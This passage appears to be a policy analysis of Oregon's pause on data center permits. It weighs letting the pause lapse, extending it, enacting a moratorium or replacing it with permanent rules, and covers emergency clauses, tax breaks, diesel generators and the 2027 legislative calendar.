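The committee's proposals could support either keeping or ending the pause. Supporters of the pause can argue that Oregon should not approve diesel generators it plans to phase out in 2029. But the committee also described conditions under which companies could build, and opponents can point out that the state can impose many of them without stopping permits.

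### The governor's bill and the legislators' plans

Kotek has promised to introduce a bill in January on water use, transparency, energy use and sources of electricity, according to The Portland Focal. That list leaves out taxes and farmland, as well as diesel generators unless they come under energy. Her policy staff met with lawmakers online in November but did not give specifics.

The legislators' competing plans come mostly from Democrats, and Representative Willy Chotzen of Portland is coordinating the House proposals. Focal News' *Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate* (2026) describes ideas that include:

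- Ending data centers' eligibility for local property tax breaks
- Taxing their equipment purchases or their use of energy and water
- Requiring them to disclose their water and power use
- Banning secrecy agreements while a project is in planning
- Requiring clean energy, and batteries instead of diesel generators
- Expanding the fees that data centers pay toward home efficiency and rooftop solar

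Disclosure requirements look easiest to pass because the industry has signaled that it can accept them. Lawmakers also largely agree on ending tax breaks, which goes further than the committee did. That agreement may not last once they discuss rural projects, because Eastern Oregon's towns rely on the payments they negotiate in return for the breaks. New taxes would need more votes, since Oregon's constitution requires three-fifths of each chamber to approve bills that raise revenue.

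### The calendar

Kotek's 60-day target for passing a bill falls around March 19, but some lawmakers expect it to take much longer. The constitution limits the session to 160 days unless two thirds of each chamber vote to extend it.

Under the state constitution, an ordinary law cannot take effect until 90 days after the legislative session ends, so passing a bill by March would not by itself put a law in place by July. Unless a bill specifies another date, it takes effect the following January 1.

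| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 19, 2027 | The session begins |
| About March 19 | Kotek's 60-day target |
| June 27 | The 160-day limit on the session |
| July 1 | Both pauses end |
| September 26 | Earliest date for an ordinary law if the session lasts 160 days |
| January 1, 2028 | Default date for an ordinary law |

Lawmakers can avoid the wait with an emergency clause, a declaration that the law is needed immediately. The clause passes with the same majority as the rest of the bill, and the law can then take effect when the governor signs it. The clause also prevents a referendum. Without it, opponents who collect enough signatures within the 90 days can suspend the law until voters decide on it, possibly as late as November 2028.

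Oregon's constitution does not allow an emergency clause in a law that regulates taxes or exemptions. If lawmakers put the permit rules and the tax changes in one bill, none of it could take effect before the fall. They would do better to pass two bills, one on permits with an emergency clause and one on taxes without one.

Companies can use the delay to sign deals under the old terms, as they did in Hillsboro before the one-year block on new tax breaks took effect in June. Lawmakers had passed that block in March, according to Clackamas County. The same could happen in 2027. Legislators could try to apply the new terms to any deal signed after they introduce the bill, but companies with signed contracts would probably sue.

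### Letting the pause lapse

The pause ends on July 1 if nobody acts. DEQ could then publish its finished drafts, complete the remaining hearings and decide applications under the existing rules. Agencies could also resume work on data center requests for state property, including any fiber-optic applications still on hold.

Letting the pause lapse is the simplest outcome for companies and the least risky for the state in court. But Kotek said she paused permits to leave room for reform, and a lapse could let the most advanced projects avoid it. If a new permit law took effect on September 26, DEQ would have almost three months to issue permits under the old rules, possibly including Amazon's Boardman permit. Some DEQ permits now last ten years, so a permit issued that summer could keep a project under the old rules into the late 2030s unless the new law also covers existing permits.

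Lawmakers could accept the gap if the new rules also apply to existing data centers. For example, a 2029 phase-out of all diesel generators would cover the Boardman campus regardless of when it got its permit. The gap matters more for siting rules, because a company cannot easily move a data center after building it.

### Extending the pause by direction

Kotek could send DEQ another letter in June, and the agency could keep holding drafts without a break. She would rely on the same disputed authority as in October, but her reasons would be weaker because she has had the committee's recommendations since December and the legislative session would be over or nearly so by late June.

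The case for an extension would depend on what lawmakers had done. If they had passed new standards that would take effect in September, Kotek could argue that a pause of less than three months would prevent companies from rushing to apply under the old ones. If they had passed nothing, she would be asking applicants to wait for the short session in February 2028, when lawmakers might again pass nothing. A judge could reasonably see that as an open-ended refusal to decide.

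An extension would also weaken the state's argument that the pause is temporary. It could keep Umatilla's case from becoming moot, which might have happened when the pause was originally due to end.

The extension would have a stronger legal basis if the Environmental Quality Commission adopted it as a temporary rule. A 180-day rule that began on July 1 would expire in late December, just before the date when new laws take effect by default. But the permit statutes might not allow even the commission to pause permits for a whole industry.

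### Enacting a moratorium

The Legislature wrote the state's permit statutes and can suspend them, so a moratorium it passed would avoid the main doubt about Kotek's letter. If it passed by her March target with an emergency clause, the moratorium could replace the letter more than three months before the letter expires. It could also cover land use approvals and building permits, which would extend it to data centers that need no air permit because they use batteries.

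Four lawmakers and two candidates proposed the three-year moratorium in August, according to the News Register's *Lawmakers propose moratorium on large data centers in Oregon* (2026). Voters have since elected several more supporters, including Senator Myrna Muñoz and Representative Tammy Carpenter, who take office in January. Brannan, who spoke to five newly elected Washington County politicians, describes the moratorium as their main goal at the state level.

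The proposal nevertheless appears to have little support among other lawmakers, according to The Portland Focal. Some who are skeptical of data centers worry that companies would move to states where they can use more coal and gas. That is a serious climate objection, but it would be weaker if other large data center states also paused. DCD reported in October that a senator in Virginia, the largest market, had proposed a three-year moratorium there.

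A three-year moratorium would also invite claims that the state had taken property without compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But the court suggested that halts of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. Companies could still sue, arguing that the moratorium was a taking in their particular case, and those that had spent the most before the law passed would have the best cases.

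What happens to pending applications would depend on the wording of the legislation. Lawmakers could return them, freeze them in place or let the most advanced ones continue. A three-year freeze could make the studies out of date, so an applicant might have to repeat its exhaust modeling or health risk assessment in 2030.

A shorter moratorium, perhaps until July 2028, would be easier to defend and could give agencies time to write rules. The Governor's Office said Kotek supports pausing new construction until statewide safeguards can become law next year. That timeline is closer to a moratorium ending in July 2028 than to a three-year one.

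### Replacing the pause with permanent rules

Permanent rules would address the complaints behind the pause most directly, but several authorities would have to act. The Legislature would have to change tax breaks, restrict secrecy agreements and impose clean energy requirements on customers of consumer-owned utilities. The Environmental Quality Commission already adopts air and water rules, so it could start work on generator standards before January.

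The main difficulty is timing, because agencies may need months to write detailed rules even if a law takes effect at once. Portland General Electric's new data center rates under the 2025 POWER Act, for example, did not take effect until July 2026. DEQ might have no new standards to apply if the pause ended as soon as a law passed, but companies could wait well into 2028 if it continued until every rule was ready.

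Lawmakers could set an interim standard by making the generator controls in DEQ's streamlined air permit the minimum for new permits until the commission adopts permanent rules. Applicants would have to pay for the equipment and revise their plans, but they could proceed, and people nearby would face much less pollution during a long blackout.

A large bill could also fail because its provisions may draw different opponents. Amazon and Google may accept disclosure but fight a diesel ban, while Eastern Oregon's legislators may accept cleaner generators but oppose cuts to tax breaks. The Data Center Coalition is preparing to oppose restrictive measures. Kotek would have a better chance of meeting her 60-day target with a narrow bill on permits and reporting, followed by separate bills on taxes and land use.

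### What a replacement law has to define

Any law that replaces the permit pause should settle five points that accounts of Kotek's letter leave unclear, or that will matter when it expires:

- **Size threshold.** The POWER Act's 20 megawatts would suit Oregon better than New York's 50, and the state's utility regulators already use it. The threshold should apply to a whole campus, so that a developer cannot divide a project into smaller buildings.
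- **Expansions.** The law could count any increase in a site's power capacity or backup generation, and add up increases over several years. It should exempt a company that replaces old generators with cleaner ones without adding capacity.
- **Pending applications.** Lawmakers need a cutoff based on an event that DEQ can date. If they spare every project whose draft permit was open for comment by October 9, 2026, Boardman can proceed under the old rules. A cutoff based on complete applications could be harder to apply, because completeness depends on DEQ's approval of a health risk assessment.
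- **City wastewater permits.** The law should cover ports as well as cities and counties, and apply only to changes that add data center wastewater. DEQ could then process routine renewals.
- **End date.** A fixed date protects applicants from an indefinite wait, but it may arrive before the new rules do. Lawmakers could end the halt when the commission adopts its rules or on July 1, 2028, whichever comes first, and have the interim standards apply if the rules are late.
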